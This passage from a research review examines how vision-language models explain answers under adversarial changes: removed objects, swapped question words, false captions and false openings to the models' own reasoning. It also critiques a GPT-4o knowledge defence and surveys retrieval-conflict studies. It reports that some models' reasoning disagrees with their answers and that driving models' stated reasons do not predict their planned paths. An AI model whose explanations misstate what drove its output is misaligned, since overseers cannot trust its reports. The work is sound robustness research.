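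Ding and colleagues also checked the automatic judge against two human annotators, who agreed with each other on 88 of 100 edits. The judge agreed with them on 83 of those 88. The choice of judge still matters, because replacing both it and the component that picks out the cited evidence lowered Gemini's score from 0.60 to 0.54. The researchers also chose questions that were sensitive to visual changes, so the scores probably overstate how often these models fail on ordinary pictures.

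The test shows that some large models continue to cite visual evidence after it has been removed from the image. These models misdescribe the picture, and general facts about rackets would not obviously correct that. Such facts might even strengthen the models' association between rackets and strings. The test still does not search for contradictions between explanations of the same image.

*MissingBench-Verified* (2026) provides further evidence that expectation plays a role. It reports results for nine deployed models on 452 photographs from which one essential part of an object had been removed. The models noticed the absence in only 40–70% of cases, although they were right about 94–100% of the original photographs. *HII-DPO* (2026) reports a similar effect with whole objects. Models of various sizes still said that a removed object was present when the rest of the scene suggested it.

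Driving models gave a different result. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) studied models that write down their reasoning and then plan a path for the car. They removed objects that three of these models had named as reasons, such as a stopped truck, for a total of 425 removals, counted separately for each model. They discarded edits that left traces, such as the glow of a removed vehicle's tail lights. The new reasoning consistently stopped mentioning the removed object. These models may have done better than those shown objects with an essential part missing because a road without a particular truck is ordinary.

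But the planned path did not always follow the new reasoning. In one case, the model Alpamayo-1.5 first planned to move right around a stopped truck. With the truck removed, it wrote that it would move left because of another vehicle, but its path stayed about the same. Even in unedited scenes, its path ended on the side it had named in only 71 of 155 cases, while another model, AutoVLA's, did in 187 of 202. This measure is crude, because a car that moves slightly right on a road that bends left will still end up on the left. An explanation can evidently change with the picture and still be a poor predictor of what the model does.

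### Misleading text in the question or the reasoning

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) tried to mislead such models with text, without changing the images. They either put a false caption before the question or started the model's reasoning with a false statement. The questions tested simple visual skills, such as judging which way an object is facing.

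Both changes substantially lowered the accuracy of five open models, all trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B by reinforcement learning. In two of them, a false opening pushed the probability of the correct option close to zero, and adding a short phrase of doubt, such as "but I think", restored much of it. Evidently, the models could still answer the question but had followed the text instead of the picture.

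The researchers then used a language model to check whether each chain of reasoning reached the same conclusion as its answer. After a false opening, many correct answers came with reasoning that supported a different option. Reasoning and answers disagreed most often in the models whose accuracy held up best. These models seem to have stayed accurate despite the false statement because their answers did not follow their reasoning.

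Four commercial models (o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro) were much more robust, both in accuracy and in agreement between reasoning and answer, with Gemini 3.1 Pro the most robust. The comparison is not quite equal, because the researchers could not write the opening of these models' reasoning directly and had to ask for it in the prompt. The commercial models often detected that a caption conflicted with the picture but did not always resolve the conflict correctly. One model reinterpreted a cooler as a "bucket" to fit the caption.

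More reasoning does not reliably protect models. *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile* (2025) found that reasoning in visual steps improved accuracy but made models more sensitive to altered images. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, further reinforcement learning raised accuracy but made the reasoning less consistent with the answers. Training on a mixture of true and false captions and reasoning openings brought accuracy with false captions close to accuracy without them, but the models remained much easier to mislead with a false start to their own reasoning.

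## Knowledge statements added to attacked visual questions, 2025

Yeh and colleagues also tried to protect their small model from the word swaps by giving it background knowledge. They adapted the idea behind KNOW, but had GPT-4o write the facts instead of looking them up in ConceptNet. This was apparently the first test of external knowledge against an attack on visual explanations, and they conclude that the added knowledge reduces contradictions. Their published evidence doesn't establish this, because they did not count contradictions and seem to have given the model a hint about the original question, before the attack changed it.

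### How the defence works

GPT-4o receives a question without the photograph and writes a short statement of general knowledge related to the question. For "Does the dress have sleeves?" it wrote that dresses can be sleeveless or have short, long or cap sleeves. A program converts the statement into vectors and joins them to the vectors for the image and the attacked question. DistilGPT2 then generates an answer and an explanation from all three.

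DistilGPT2 had not learned to use such statements, so the researchers fine-tuned it (trained it further) until its accuracy recovered. They fine-tuned it separately for VQA-X, with 29,000 training examples, and A-OKVQA, with 17,100.

GPT-4o can write something about almost any question, so the defence avoids KNOW's problem of missing entries. But GPT-4o writes new text each time, so people can't check and correct the facts in advance.

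### An earlier method for text questions

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Generated Knowledge Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning*, had already used a language model as a source of knowledge, but only for text questions and without an attacker. They gave GPT-3 an instruction, five examples and a new question, and it wrote up to 20 statements. Each example paired a question with a fact that helps to answer it without giving the answer away. One paired a question about how many wings penguins have with the fact that birds have two wings and a penguin is a bird.

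A second model then answered the question once without a statement and once with each statement. The score of an answer a was its highest probability in any of these attempts:

score(a) = max p(a | statement m, question), for m = 0, 1, ..., M

Here m = 0 stands for the attempt without a statement, and M is the number of statements. In one example, the question was where a heifer's master lives. Without a statement, the model gave "slaughter house" a probability of 0.89 and "farm house" 0.01. With the statement that the master of a heifer is a farmer, the model gave "farm house" 0.92. Since 0.92 is higher than 0.89, the model's final answer was "farm house".

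The model also attempts the question without a statement, so an unhelpful statement can do harm only if it makes the model more confident in a wrong answer. Yeh and colleagues' defence has no such fallback, because it supplies one statement and the model always receives it.

Liu and colleagues also had two experts read statements that had changed an answer from wrong to right or the reverse. The experts judged 83% of them factually correct, 72% helpful and 13% harmful. Even among the statements that had led the model to a wrong answer, they judged 21% helpful. GPT-4o is much stronger than GPT-3 and probably makes fewer factual errors, but Yeh and colleagues report no similar check of its statements.

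Using GPT-3 only to supply knowledge made sense because a smaller, specially trained model that received its statements answered questions better than GPT-3 did. On CommonsenseQA, the smaller model chose the right answer 85.34% of the time, compared with 71.58% for GPT-3. The reason for using GPT-4o this way is less clear, since it can answer questions about photographs directly and the defence already calls it for every question. Yeh and colleagues do not compare the defended model with GPT-4o.

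### The neat room and the invitational

Yeh and colleagues give two examples of the defence. In the first, the original question is "Is this room clean?", the correct answer is yes, and the human explanation is "Everything is spotless and in its place." When the attack replaced "clean" with "neat", the model still answered yes but explained, "There is a toilet and a sink." GPT-4o supplied the statement that cleanliness depends on the absence of dirt, dust or clutter and is partly subjective. With this statement added to the question, the model explained, "there is no dirt or clutter on the floor."

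This is a much better reason to call a room neat, but the defence repaired an irrelevant explanation rather than a contradiction. Under the plural attack, the model had explained its answer by saying that there was no dirt or stains on the walls. A room can have clean walls, a toilet and a sink, so the two explanations do not give the contradictory arguments that Camburu and colleagues require for an inconsistency.

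It is also unclear how much the repair depended on the photograph. GPT-4o's statement contains both "dirt" and "clutter", so a model that had already chosen "yes" could produce the new explanation by putting "no" in front of those words and adding "on the floor". One could test this by editing the photograph to add clothes scattered on the floor and asking again, much as Ding and colleagues did with other details. If the model still reported no clutter, it would have taken its explanation from the statement rather than from the photograph.

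The second example, the costumed crowd, did involve a contradiction. When the attack changed "event" to "invitational", the model answered no and said there were no people in the picture. GPT-4o's statement described events as organised gatherings of people, such as conferences, concerts or sports. With this statement added, the model answered yes and explained, "There are people dressed up."

The costumes are not in GPT-4o's statement, so the model probably used the photograph here. But "yes" is clearly right only for the original question, since such a crowd is probably not at an invitational. Yeh and colleagues count the answer as a success because they compare it with the answer to the original question.

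Both repaired answers are "yes", so describing a concept may make the model more likely to report that the concept applies. Examples where the right answer is "no", such as dirty rooms or empty streets, would help settle this.

### What the scores measure

To test the defence on a larger scale, Yeh and colleagues compared the plural attack, the word swaps, and the word swaps with GPT-4o's statements added. They scored the explanations for all answers and again for correct answers only. They report that the defence improved the explanations in both cases, and that for all answers together the improvement was larger than the damage from the word swaps.

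The reported drops from the word swaps were only a few percent, which left the defence little to recover. The drops were also measured against the plural attack, so even a full recovery would only return the model to its performance on questions like "Is this rooms clean?" Because the comparison does not include unaltered questions, with or without the statements, it can't show whether the defence makes the model worse when there is no attack.

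The scores for correct answers also cover different questions in each condition. In the invitational example, the attacked model's false explanation was left out because its answer was wrong, while the defended model's explanation was included because its answer counts as correct. The average can therefore change even if no explanation in the original set got better. On A-OKVQA, the filter probably removes most of the explanations, since the same kind of model answered only about a third of the questions correctly under the image attacks.

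The set also depends on which answers count as correct. Sammani and colleagues accept any answer to a VQA-X question that a human annotator gave, but such lists can exclude reasonable answers. In an example from He and colleagues, a photograph shows a screen during Windows 7 setup. Asked what the screen says, GPT-4o answered "set up windows", which counted as wrong because the list contained only variants of the product's name.

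Most of the scores measure overlap with human explanations, and in the published examples they would hardly register the repairs. The human explanation for the clean room shares two of the seven words in "There is a toilet and a sink", namely "is" and "and". It shares only one of the nine words in "there is no dirt or clutter on the floor". By this measure, the defence made the explanation worse. In the other example, the human explanation is "There are people gathered in cosplay." The false explanation that there are no people in the picture matches it in four of seven words, and the true one about people dressed up in three of five, which is nearly the same share. (Longer runs of words do favour the true explanation, and other human explanations of the same photographs could change these counts.)

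Better overlap scores would also be weak evidence of better explanations. Schuff, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Does External Knowledge Help Explainable Natural Language Inference?*, added several kinds of commonsense knowledge to models trained on e-SNLI and then had people rate the explanations. The rated models' BLEU scores ranged from 18.84 to 29.01, but people's ratings of whether the explanations were correct or included common sense did not reflect these large differences. Adding statements from COMET lowered BLEU from 19.71 to 18.84, while adding vectors derived from ConceptNet raised it to 20.1.

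When a defence gives a model information from outside the picture, the model may repeat that information whether or not the picture supports it. Automatic scores can fail to detect this. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) compares several versions of a visual explanation model. One version added information to its explanations that came from neither the image nor the accompanying sentence, but METEOR and BERTScore did not reflect the difference.

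Other tests would have suited the defence better. Sammani et al. check whether a second program can work out the answer from the explanation. On VQA-X, it succeeded 86.35% of the time with human explanations and 77.82% of the time with NLX-GPT's. An explanation that mentions a toilet and a sink would presumably not help the program decide whether a room is neat. He et al. score how well an explanation rules out other answers separately from how well it fits the image. The toilet and sink explanation would score badly on ruling out other answers but probably well on fitting the image. The explanation about dirt and clutter would score well on ruling out other answers, and its image score would show whether it was true.

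Measuring contradictions would require comparing the model's explanations of the original and altered questions for each photograph, then reporting how many pairs contradict each other with and without GPT-4o's statement. Yeh and colleagues did not do this for images, although Jang and colleagues did a version of it for text.

### A statement about the question before the attack

In the sleeves example, Yeh and colleagues took the knowledge statement from the "benign" question, "Does the dress have sleeves?", and added it to the attacked question, "Does the gown have sleeves?" They consider the statement helpful because it relates gowns to dresses.

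The other two examples fit this pattern. The statement for the neat room is about cleanliness, and the attack had removed the word "clean". The statement for the invitational describes events and does not mention invitationals. GPT-4o therefore seems to have written its statements about the original questions throughout the experiment.

Researchers who carry out an attack have both the original question and the altered one, but a system under attack receives only the altered one. If a user asks whether a photograph was taken at an invitational, the system can't query GPT-4o about the word "event", because nothing it receives shows that an attacker replaced that word with "invitational". The defence as tested partly reverses the attack by giving the model the original word, or one closely related to it.

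Yeh and colleagues took their statements from the question after the attacker had replaced it. KNOW avoided this problem on e-SNLI because it took its facts from the premise, which the attack could not change.

The defence might still partly work with statements about the altered questions. GPT-4o would probably describe a gown as a kind of dress and a neat room as free of clutter. The benefit should be largest when the new word is a rare synonym of the old one, because a small model may have seen "gown" much less often than "dress". For "invitational", GPT-4o would probably describe a competition for invited participants. The small model might then answer "no" with good reason, but the scores would count this as a failure of the defence.

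A system could use the original question in one situation, when the same user asks both versions about one photograph. It could save the statement from the first question and reuse it for the second, so that both answers start from the same background, as with KNOW. But it would have to recognise that the two questions are about the same thing. An attacker could also ask the altered question first and so determine which statement the system saves.

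### Would any extra sentence have helped?

Unlike the attacked model, the defended model receives knowledge statements and has had additional or different training. The published comparison does not separate the effects of these two differences. Yeh and colleagues report no results for a model with the same fine-tuning but no statements, or for a model given irrelevant statements of the same length.

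Liu and colleagues included controls of this kind for text questions. Besides generated knowledge, they tried random sentences from GPT-3 and GPT-3's continuations of the question. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. In NumerSense the model fills in a missing number, in CommonsenseQA 2.0 it judges whether a statement is true, and in QASC it answers school science questions. UnifiedQA and Unicorn were trained on the task being tested, but T5 was not.

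| Questions and model | No statement | Random sentences | Continuations | Generated knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NumerSense, T5 | 67.5 | 68.5 | 70.5 | 78.0 |
| CommonsenseQA, T5 | 39.89 | 21.79 | 42.51 | 47.26 |
| QASC, T5 | 48.16 | 49.35 | 55.83 | 58.32 |
| CommonsenseQA, UnifiedQA | 85.18 | 85.42 | 85.34 | 85.34 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0, Unicorn | 69.9 | 70.37 | 70.92 | 72.37 |
| QASC, UnifiedQA | 81.75 | 82.18 | 82.61 | 84.02 |

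For T5, the content of the sentences clearly mattered on CommonsenseQA, where random sentences cut its accuracy by almost half and generated knowledge raised it by more than seven points. But on QASC, continuations of the question, which GPT-3 wrote without being asked for facts, provided about three quarters of the gain from generated knowledge. All the gains were smaller for the models with task training. On CommonsenseQA, UnifiedQA did as well with random sentences as with generated knowledge.

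DistilGPT2 was also trained on its task, so the last three rows are the closer comparison. They suggest that relevant statements can help a task-trained model, but that a small improvement may be unrelated to their content. The comparison is imperfect because Liu and colleagues did not train their models to use the statements. Such training can make the content matter even less. Fu and colleagues found that several models trained with random facts did about as well as those trained with matching ones, and Raman and colleagues got similar results with heavily altered knowledge graphs.

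A good control for the defence would pair real statements with the wrong questions. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* applies this idea to the worked examples in a language model's prompt. It swaps explanations between examples from the same dataset in one condition and uses explanations from a different subject in another. Swapping within a dataset sometimes did little harm, and on one dataset it helped slightly. Explanations from another subject consistently led to lower accuracy than faithful ones, but the models still answered many questions correctly.

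For the visual defence, this would mean adding an unrelated statement to the question about the neat room, such as one about sleeves or the boiling point of water. If the explanations improved as much as they did with GPT-4o's knowledge, that knowledge would not be the reason for the improvement.

### A true statement about the wrong dress

Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that the defence depends on a relevant statement, and they give an example in which GPT-4o did not provide one. It wrote that "the dress" might refer to a dress that became famous on the internet in 2015 because people disagreed about its colours. This was little use in answering a question about a dress in an ordinary photograph.

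The mistake is understandable because GPT-4o received only the words of the question, not the photograph that would show which dress it was about, and "the dress" is the name of that internet phenomenon. When ConceptNet has no suitable entry, a lookup returns nothing or something visibly odd, whereas GPT-4o wrote a fluent sentence that looks like any other statement.

The sentence about the famous dress is also true, so checking facts would not have removed it. Liu and colleagues found that 86% of the harmful statements that led to a wrong answer were factually wrong, and they recommended making generated knowledge more factual. To remove a true but irrelevant statement, a filter would have to judge relevance, preferably with access to the picture. Yeh and colleagues don't say how often GPT-4o wrote such statements.

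### No results for the image attack

Yeh and colleagues report results for the defence only against altered questions, not against the attack that removes an object from the photograph. General knowledge is less suited to countering that attack, because a definition of a surfboard can't show whether the picture contains one.

A knowledge statement might still help a model make better use of what remains in an attacked image. After the attack removed the dog from the pond, the model answered that the picture showed the ocean. The human explanation for the correct answer was that the opposite shore is close by. A statement that ponds are small, with a far shore that is usually visible, could have directed the model to this evidence. For the question about the old photograph, a similar statement could mislead the model. GPT-4o might well mention that old photographs are often black and white,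 and the attacked model had already called a colour picture black and white.

A test of the defence against removed objects would also need new human explanations, since the existing ones mention the objects that are gone.

### Related and later work

By late 2026 no published study appears to have repeated the experiment, either with the missing controls or with larger models. Other researchers have used language models to improve visual explanations, but in settings without an attacker. *RAPPER*, from 2024, trains its model in two stages. The first uses a large language model to produce rationales supported by general facts. The second uses reinforcement learning to add facts about the image, because a plausible explanation can still contradict the picture. The defence by Yeh and colleagues has a counterpart to the first stage but not the second.

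*NLKI* (2025) partly addresses the problem with the dress. It gives the language model information about the objects in the picture before the model writes its explanation. The explanation then serves as added knowledge for a small vision-language model. If the objects included a bride and a church, the explanation would be much less likely to be about the famous dress.

The closest later defence, *PDA* (2026), protects vision-language models against altered images without using outside knowledge. It rewords the question in several ways, splits each version into simpler questions and combines the answers. In the published examples, the altered images made models answer wrongly about a type of soup, the colour of someone's clothes, or whether a scene was in daylight. Some versions of a question still led to the wrong answer, but most supported the right one, so the combined answer was correct.

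The same approach might work against swapped words. Rewordings of "Is this room neat?" would probably include "tidy" and "clean", so a system could recover the original question, or something close to it, without having seen it. But the published examples concern answers and captions, not explanations, which are harder to combine because two good explanations of the same answer may have nothing in common.

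Larger models, which Yeh and colleagues left to future work, may benefit less from this kind of knowledge, because they are unlikely to need a definition of "neat". In the tests by Liu and colleagues, the smallest models also gained the most, although even GPT-3 improved by 9.0% when given statements it had generated.

Yeh and colleagues also planned to try having the model reason step by step before it answers. More recent evidence gives little reason to expect that asking for explanations will be enough. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) gave vision-language models helpful, misleading and conflicting hints, some in words and some in the image, while keeping the question and the correct answer the same. Asking the models to cite evidence and acknowledge the hints did not consistently make them more resistant. In one comparison, a model mentioned the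 hints more often and also chose the wrong answer they suggested more often.

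## Knowledge that is noisy, irrelevant or at odds with the image, 2025–2026

Added text can be unhelpful even when no attacker has tampered with it, as GPT-4o's statement about the famous dress was. Studies of visual question answering from 2025 and 2026 show how much harm such text can do. They measure whether models answer correctly, not whether their explanations contradict each other under attack, but they are still the best evidence on when added knowledge helps or misleads a vision-language model.

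### Retriever, explainer and reader

The most detailed tests for small models are in *NLKI*, which combines retrieved and generated knowledge. The system has three parts:

1. The retriever searches about 1.5 million everyday facts from Open Mind Common Sense, the volunteer project from which ConceptNet grew, and returns those closest to the question.
2. The explainer, Llama-3.1-8B, receives the question, the facts and a description of the picture in words. It writes one short sentence to help answer the question.
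3. The reader, a small vision-language model, receives the picture, the question and Llama's sentence, and chooses an answer.

Llama never sees the picture. Other programs describe it by captioning the whole scene, captioning separate regions and listing the objects they detect.

The researchers tried three reader models, ViLT, VisualBERT and FLAVA, each with at most about 240 million parameters. They trained and tested them on A-OKVQA, e-SNLI-VE and CRIC, which contains 494,000 automatically generated questions that combine what a photograph shows with everyday facts. The models answer questions but don't write explanations of their own.

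### A poor explanation can be worse than none

The table shows FLAVA's accuracy in percent with different kinds of added text. The plain caption is one sentence about the picture. The detailed description includes captions for separate regions and a list of objects. Llama received retrieved facts in all three cases.

| Text added to the question | CRIC | A-OKVQA | e-SNLI-VE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.11 | 33.07 | 79.93 |
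| Llama's explanation, from a plain caption | 50.45 | 39.71 | 69.29 |
| Llama's explanation, from a detailed description | 75.02 | 47.85 | 81.54 |
| The dataset's own explanation | 82.36 | 72.65 | 93.04 |
| Llama's explanation, from a plain caption and the correct answer | 97.34 | 90.03 | 98.11 |

(For A-OKVQA, the paper's conclusion gives different figures, a rise from 46% to 54%, which don't match its results table.)

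On CRIC, explanations based on a plain caption lowered FLAVA's accuracy by more than 22 points, from about 73%. FLAVA could have kept that accuracy by using the picture alone, so it evidently gave the explanations too much weight. ViLT and VisualBERT also did worse with these explanations on CRIC. Poor descriptions don't always lower accuracy, however, since the same kind of explanation helped FLAVA and VisualBERT on A-OKVQA.

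In one CRIC example, Llama's answer depended on how the picture was described. The picture shows a fruit stand with an orange partly hidden behind a box. The caption mentioned only "many different types of food", and the object detector listed only bananas. Llama wrote that a banana was behind the box, although the bananas were in front. With captions of separate regions, it correctly wrote that the orange was behind the box.

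### Invented details can still lead to right answers

The researchers checked about 1,500 explanations for hallucinations, which they defined as details that the picture, the question and the retrieved facts don't support. In one case, Llama mentioned apples although the picture showed none. They found invented or irrelevant details in 51% of the explanations that Llama wrote with the correct answer in its prompt, compared with 18.5% of those from the detailed description.

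The two prompts differ in more than one way. The first supplied the correct answer but only a plain caption, so the 51% may reflect the thin description as well as pressure to justify a given answer. Even so, the explanations with more inventions led to much higher accuracy because they revealed the answer. High reader accuracy is therefore not evidence that the added text is true.

If a model repeats an invented detail from the added text, it can give a correct answer with a false explanation. It may then contradict itself when answering another question about the same part of the picture.

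Some errors came from the datasets rather than the knowledge. In a sample of 1,000 CRIC training items, about 180 had wrong labels. One picture of an aircraft was labelled "grass" when the right answer was "water", so a correct explanation contradicted the label. Training FLAVA with a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels raised its accuracy on CRIC from 75.02% to 77.85%. That gain is larger than the gain from the explanations, although the main results don't include a test of this loss without explanations.

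### More facts, lower accuracy

The researchers also gave the retrieved facts directly to the readers, without Llama. A single fact lowered accuracy for all three models on all three datasets, and adding more often made matters worse. On CRIC, ViLT's accuracy changed as follows:

| Facts added | ViLT's accuracy on CRIC (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 72.99 |
| 1 | 71.38 |
| 2 | 71.64 |
| 3 | 62.00 |
| 5 | 38.30 |

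The effect depends on the model and the task. FLAVA's accuracy on e-SNLI-VE hardly changed, falling from 79.93% with no facts to 78.72% with five. Some of the other results look unreliable. FLAVA's reported scores on CRIC and A-OKVQA are identical, at 31.51% with two facts and 25.84% with five, which suggests a copying error.

Adding facts one at a time didn't solve the problem. In another test, each reader answered five times, with a different fact each time, and its most common answer became its final answer. ViLT scored 69.08% on CRIC this way, still below its score without facts.

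One problem with RExC's lookup was that it sometimes found no facts, whereas this retriever always returns the nearest facts, however distant they are. For the question "Is there a place that is in blue and is liquid?", it first returned facts such as "Liquid oxygen is pale blue". After further training on CRIC questions, it returned "The ocean is a liquid" and "The ocean is blue", but also "Ocean tides shape coastlines". The last fact is true and on the right subject, but it doesn't help answer the question.

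Retrieved facts were more useful to Llama. With them, its explanations overlapped more with the datasets' own, and the BLEU-1 score rose from 25.88 to 31.08 on CRIC and from 39.13 to 41.15 on A-OKVQA. A language model can leave out an irrelevant fact or connect two relevant ones, which a small reader apparently does badly.

Overlap with reference explanations is again a poor guide to usefulness. In one comparison on CRIC, the retrieved facts had a ROUGE-1 score of 80.95 against the dataset's explanations, while Llama's explanations scored 29.77. Yet the facts lowered the readers' accuracy, and Llama's best explanations raised it.

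### Commonsense triplets for larger models

Larger models can benefit from retrieved facts too, provided the selection is good. Yang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *MAGIC-VQA*, used ATOMIC2020, a graph of 1.33 million triplets about objects, events and social situations. Their method works as follows:

1. A program turns the picture, the question and an automatic caption into vectors, and retrieves the triplets closest to each.
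2. It selects a mix of types suited to the dataset, such as mostly facts about physical objects for science questions, and labels each triplet as having high, medium or low relevance.
3. A small neural network reads a graph that connects the triplets to the picture, question and caption, and scores the possible answers.
4. The large model receives the picture, the question, the caption, the labelled triplets and the scores.

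A triplet gets a low relevance label if its similarity score is more than half a standard deviation below the average, and a high one if its score is at least half a standard deviation above.

The researchers tested the method on ScienceQA (school science), TextVQA (questions about text in photographs) and MMMU (college-level questions, some about medical images or sheet music). The table gives accuracy in percent.

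| Model | Added information | ScienceQA | TextVQA | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | None | 71.39 | 75.30 | 51.10 |
| Qwen2-VL | Triplets without labels | 75.11 | 78.50 | 56.00 |
| Qwen2-VL | Full method | 77.12 | 79.80 | 58.72 |
| GPT-4o mini | None | 76.45 | 78.98 | 55.89 |
| GPT-4o mini | Triplets without labels | 80.07 | 81.73 | 59.30 |
| GPT-4o mini | Full method | 82.50 | 83.37 | 61.03 |

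These gains of 4 to 8 points are evidence that larger models also need commonsense knowledge. But part of the benefit may come from the triplets directing the model to the right part of the picture. In one example, the correct answer was the name of a beer, "big buff ale", and the triplets included one about beverage dispensers serving as beer taps in bars. The model had to read the name in the photograph, since a commonsense graph would not be expected to supply it.

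The choice of triplets mattered. On ScienceQA, a mix dominated by facts about physical objects raised Qwen2-VL's accuracy to 75.11%, while a mix dominated by events raised it only to 72.41%, about a quarter of the gain. The event-heavy mix is the closest thing in the main results to a control with irrelevant facts, and it still did slightly better than no facts. The researchers chose the proportions separately for each dataset, with GPT-4's help. A system in ordinary use would have to work out the right mix for each question.

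Triplets retrieved from the picture helped more than those retrieved from the question or the caption, for all five models on all three datasets. The picture's triplets, like KNOW's facts on e-SNLI, would stay the same if an attack changed the question. Yang and colleagues didn't test altered questions, but the result suggests that a defence could take its facts from the picture without losing accuracy.

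### When the text contradicts the picture

Irrelevant knowledge does not help the model, or distracts it. A harder case is a knowledge conflict, in which the added text, the image and what the model learned in training support different answers.

*Words or Vision* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 5,500 questions about photographs, documents, mathematical figures and websites. For most questions, GPT-4o wrote a true description that gave away the right answer and a false one that pointed to a wrong answer. A third condition used unrelated passages from Wikipedia. The researchers always warned the model that the text might contain errors.

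The table shows accuracy in percent on ordinary questions about photographs. The researchers also trained two of the models on 1,000 examples that included true, false and unrelated text.

| Model | No added text | True description | False description | Unrelated passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.45 | 92.32 | 28.69 | 79.43 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B, after training | 77.48 | 87.56 | 71.25 | 77.32 |
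| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.51 | 92.76 | 50.79 | 83.70 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, after training | 84.18 | 87.01 | 82.72 | 84.00 |

Unrelated passages did little harm, but false descriptions made both models miss answers they could have found in the picture. Commercial models were more robust, though all of these models are now old. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78.39% to 70.75%, while Claude Sonnet's rose slightly, from 66.88% to 68.17%.

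Telling the models to focus on the image helped only a little, raising LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy when given false descriptions to 34.27%. Training worked much better, but it also made the models benefit less from true descriptions. A model trained to rely less on added text will probably also benefit less from good knowledge.

Text can mislead models more when it is relevant to the question. Deng and colleagues used a search program to find passages that resembled the question but were unrelated to the picture. The models followed the text more often when the resemblance was closer. The statement about the famous dress fits this pattern.

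### Accurate general knowledge can also conflict with a picture

Even a true general statement can support a wrong answer if the picture is unusual. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) uses 469 pictures of recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, and asks models either what colour the object in the picture is or what colour such an object usually is. The statement "Strawberries are red" would help with the second question but suggest the wrong answer to the first.

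An image can outweigh what a model learned in training. In an example from *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025), two models completed the sentence "The wolf is howling at the". Without a picture, LLaVA-NeXT gave "moon" a probability of 78% and Gemma 3 gave it 100%. With a picture that suggested the sun instead, LLaVA-NeXT gave "sun" 26% and "moon" 17%, while Gemma 3 gave "sun" 44% and "moon" 0.02%.

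Not all models prefer text to pictures. *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (2025) paired pictures with captions that didn't match and asked about one or the other. LLaVA-1.5 sometimes followed the caption when asked about the picture, but InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision often followed the picture when asked what the caption said.

### The order of the evidence can change the answer

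Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, showed that even the format of a passage can affect whether a model believes it. They first asked each of 13 models a factual question five times and kept only questions to which it gave the same answer every time. Then they added a passage that contradicted this answer, either as ordinary text or as a picture of the same text. They scored the difference as

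G = 100 × (P − T) / (P + T),

where P is how often the model followed the passage as a picture and T is how often it followed it as text. Zero means that the format made no difference. On one dataset, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a score of 42.86, which means that it followed the picture version two and a half times as often. GPT-5.4 scored 15.29, and the ten open models were all within ten points of zero.

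Each model then received two passages, one as text and one as a picture, that contradicted each other and the model's own answer. On the same dataset, 8 of the 13 models reversed their preference between text and picture when the order changed, and 7 of those 8 favoured whichever came last. InternVL3-8B scored −93.03 when the text came last, an almost complete preference for text, and +58.77 when the picture came last.

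This seems to conflict with a result from Deng and colleagues, who found that Phi-3.5 relied more on text when the text came before the picture. But their pictures were photographs, charts and web pages, whereas Lee and colleagues used pictures of written passages. The two studies also used different models, so there may be no general rule about which position has more influence.

The order of the inputs could itself cause the contradictions that the defence is meant to prevent. If a system puts a knowledge statement before the photograph for one question and after it for another, the model may rely on the statement in one case and the photograph in the other. A fixed order would remove this cause but wouldn't ensure that the model relies on the right source.

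### How often retrieval spoils a right answer

In *CC-VQA*, Hong, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied conflicts between retrieved articles and what a model learned in training. They tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on InfoSeek, a dataset of questions about things shown in photographs, such as a plant's family or a building's history. Retrieving sections from 100,000 Wikipedia articles raised accuracy from 23.7% to 41.8%, but it also turned some correct answers into wrong ones.

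On a sample of 10,000 questions, they report a "helpful ratio" of 16.82% for answers that retrieval corrected and a "harmful ratio" of 10.53% for answers that it changed from right to wrong. It is unclear what these are percentages of. If both were shares of all the questions, retrieval would have raised accuracy by only about six points, compared with 18 on the full dataset. In one passage, the researchers describe the harmful ratio as a share of the questions the model had answered correctly without retrieval.

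Their method, CC-VQA, makes the model compare the competing claims with the picture:

1. The model writes down its own answer and the background knowledge that supports it.
2. For this text and each retrieved section, it lists the visible features that are relevant to the claims.
3. It summarises where the sources disagree and which visual details could settle the matter. In one example, different answers about a mushroom depend on its stem.
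4. A program scores each sentence for its relevance to the question and the picture, and reduces the influence of the least relevant sentences.
5. The model answers, with the relevance scores helping to determine how much the retrieved text affects each word.

The fourth step uses the formula

r = ½ × [similarity(question, sentence) + similarity(picture, sentence)].

EVA-CLIP, a relative of CLIP, computes the similarities using a version of the question reworded to name what the picture shows. The program then makes the least relevant sentences seem shorter to the language model, which keeps track of word order by numbering positions. Each word or word fragment in these sentences advances the count by 0.5 instead of 1. The retrieved sections contained 107 sentences on average, and for 90% of the questions, the answer was in the most relevant quarter of the sentences.

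For the fifth step, the program estimates the degree of conflict as

conflict = σ(D + H + K + 0.1).

D measures how much the model's predictions differ with and without the retrieved text, and H compares their uncertainty. K is larger when the sentences are less relevant or when the relevance is spread over many of them. The function σ converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1, which controls how the program blends the two predictions.

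CC-VQA lowered the harmful ratio by about a quarter, from 10.53% to 7.69%, and raised the helpful ratio to 18.63%. Accuracy on the full dataset rose from 41.8% to 45.1%. In the sample, comparing claims with the picture added 1.9 points, adjusting the influence of retrieved text on each word 0.8, and compressing the less relevant sentences 0.9.

Better retrieval would help more than better handling of conflicts, but it wouldn't eliminate errors. With the correct article section inserted by hand, ordinary retrieval reached 55.3% accuracy and CC-VQA reached 66.5%, so even CC-VQA got about a third of the questions wrong.

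The defence by Yeh and colleagues lacks this comparison with visible features. With CC-VQA's approach, the model would check the image of the neat room for dirt or clutter before using a statement about them. It would still have to interpret the image correctly, and the method adds several steps to each question.

### Relevant text can draw attention from the picture

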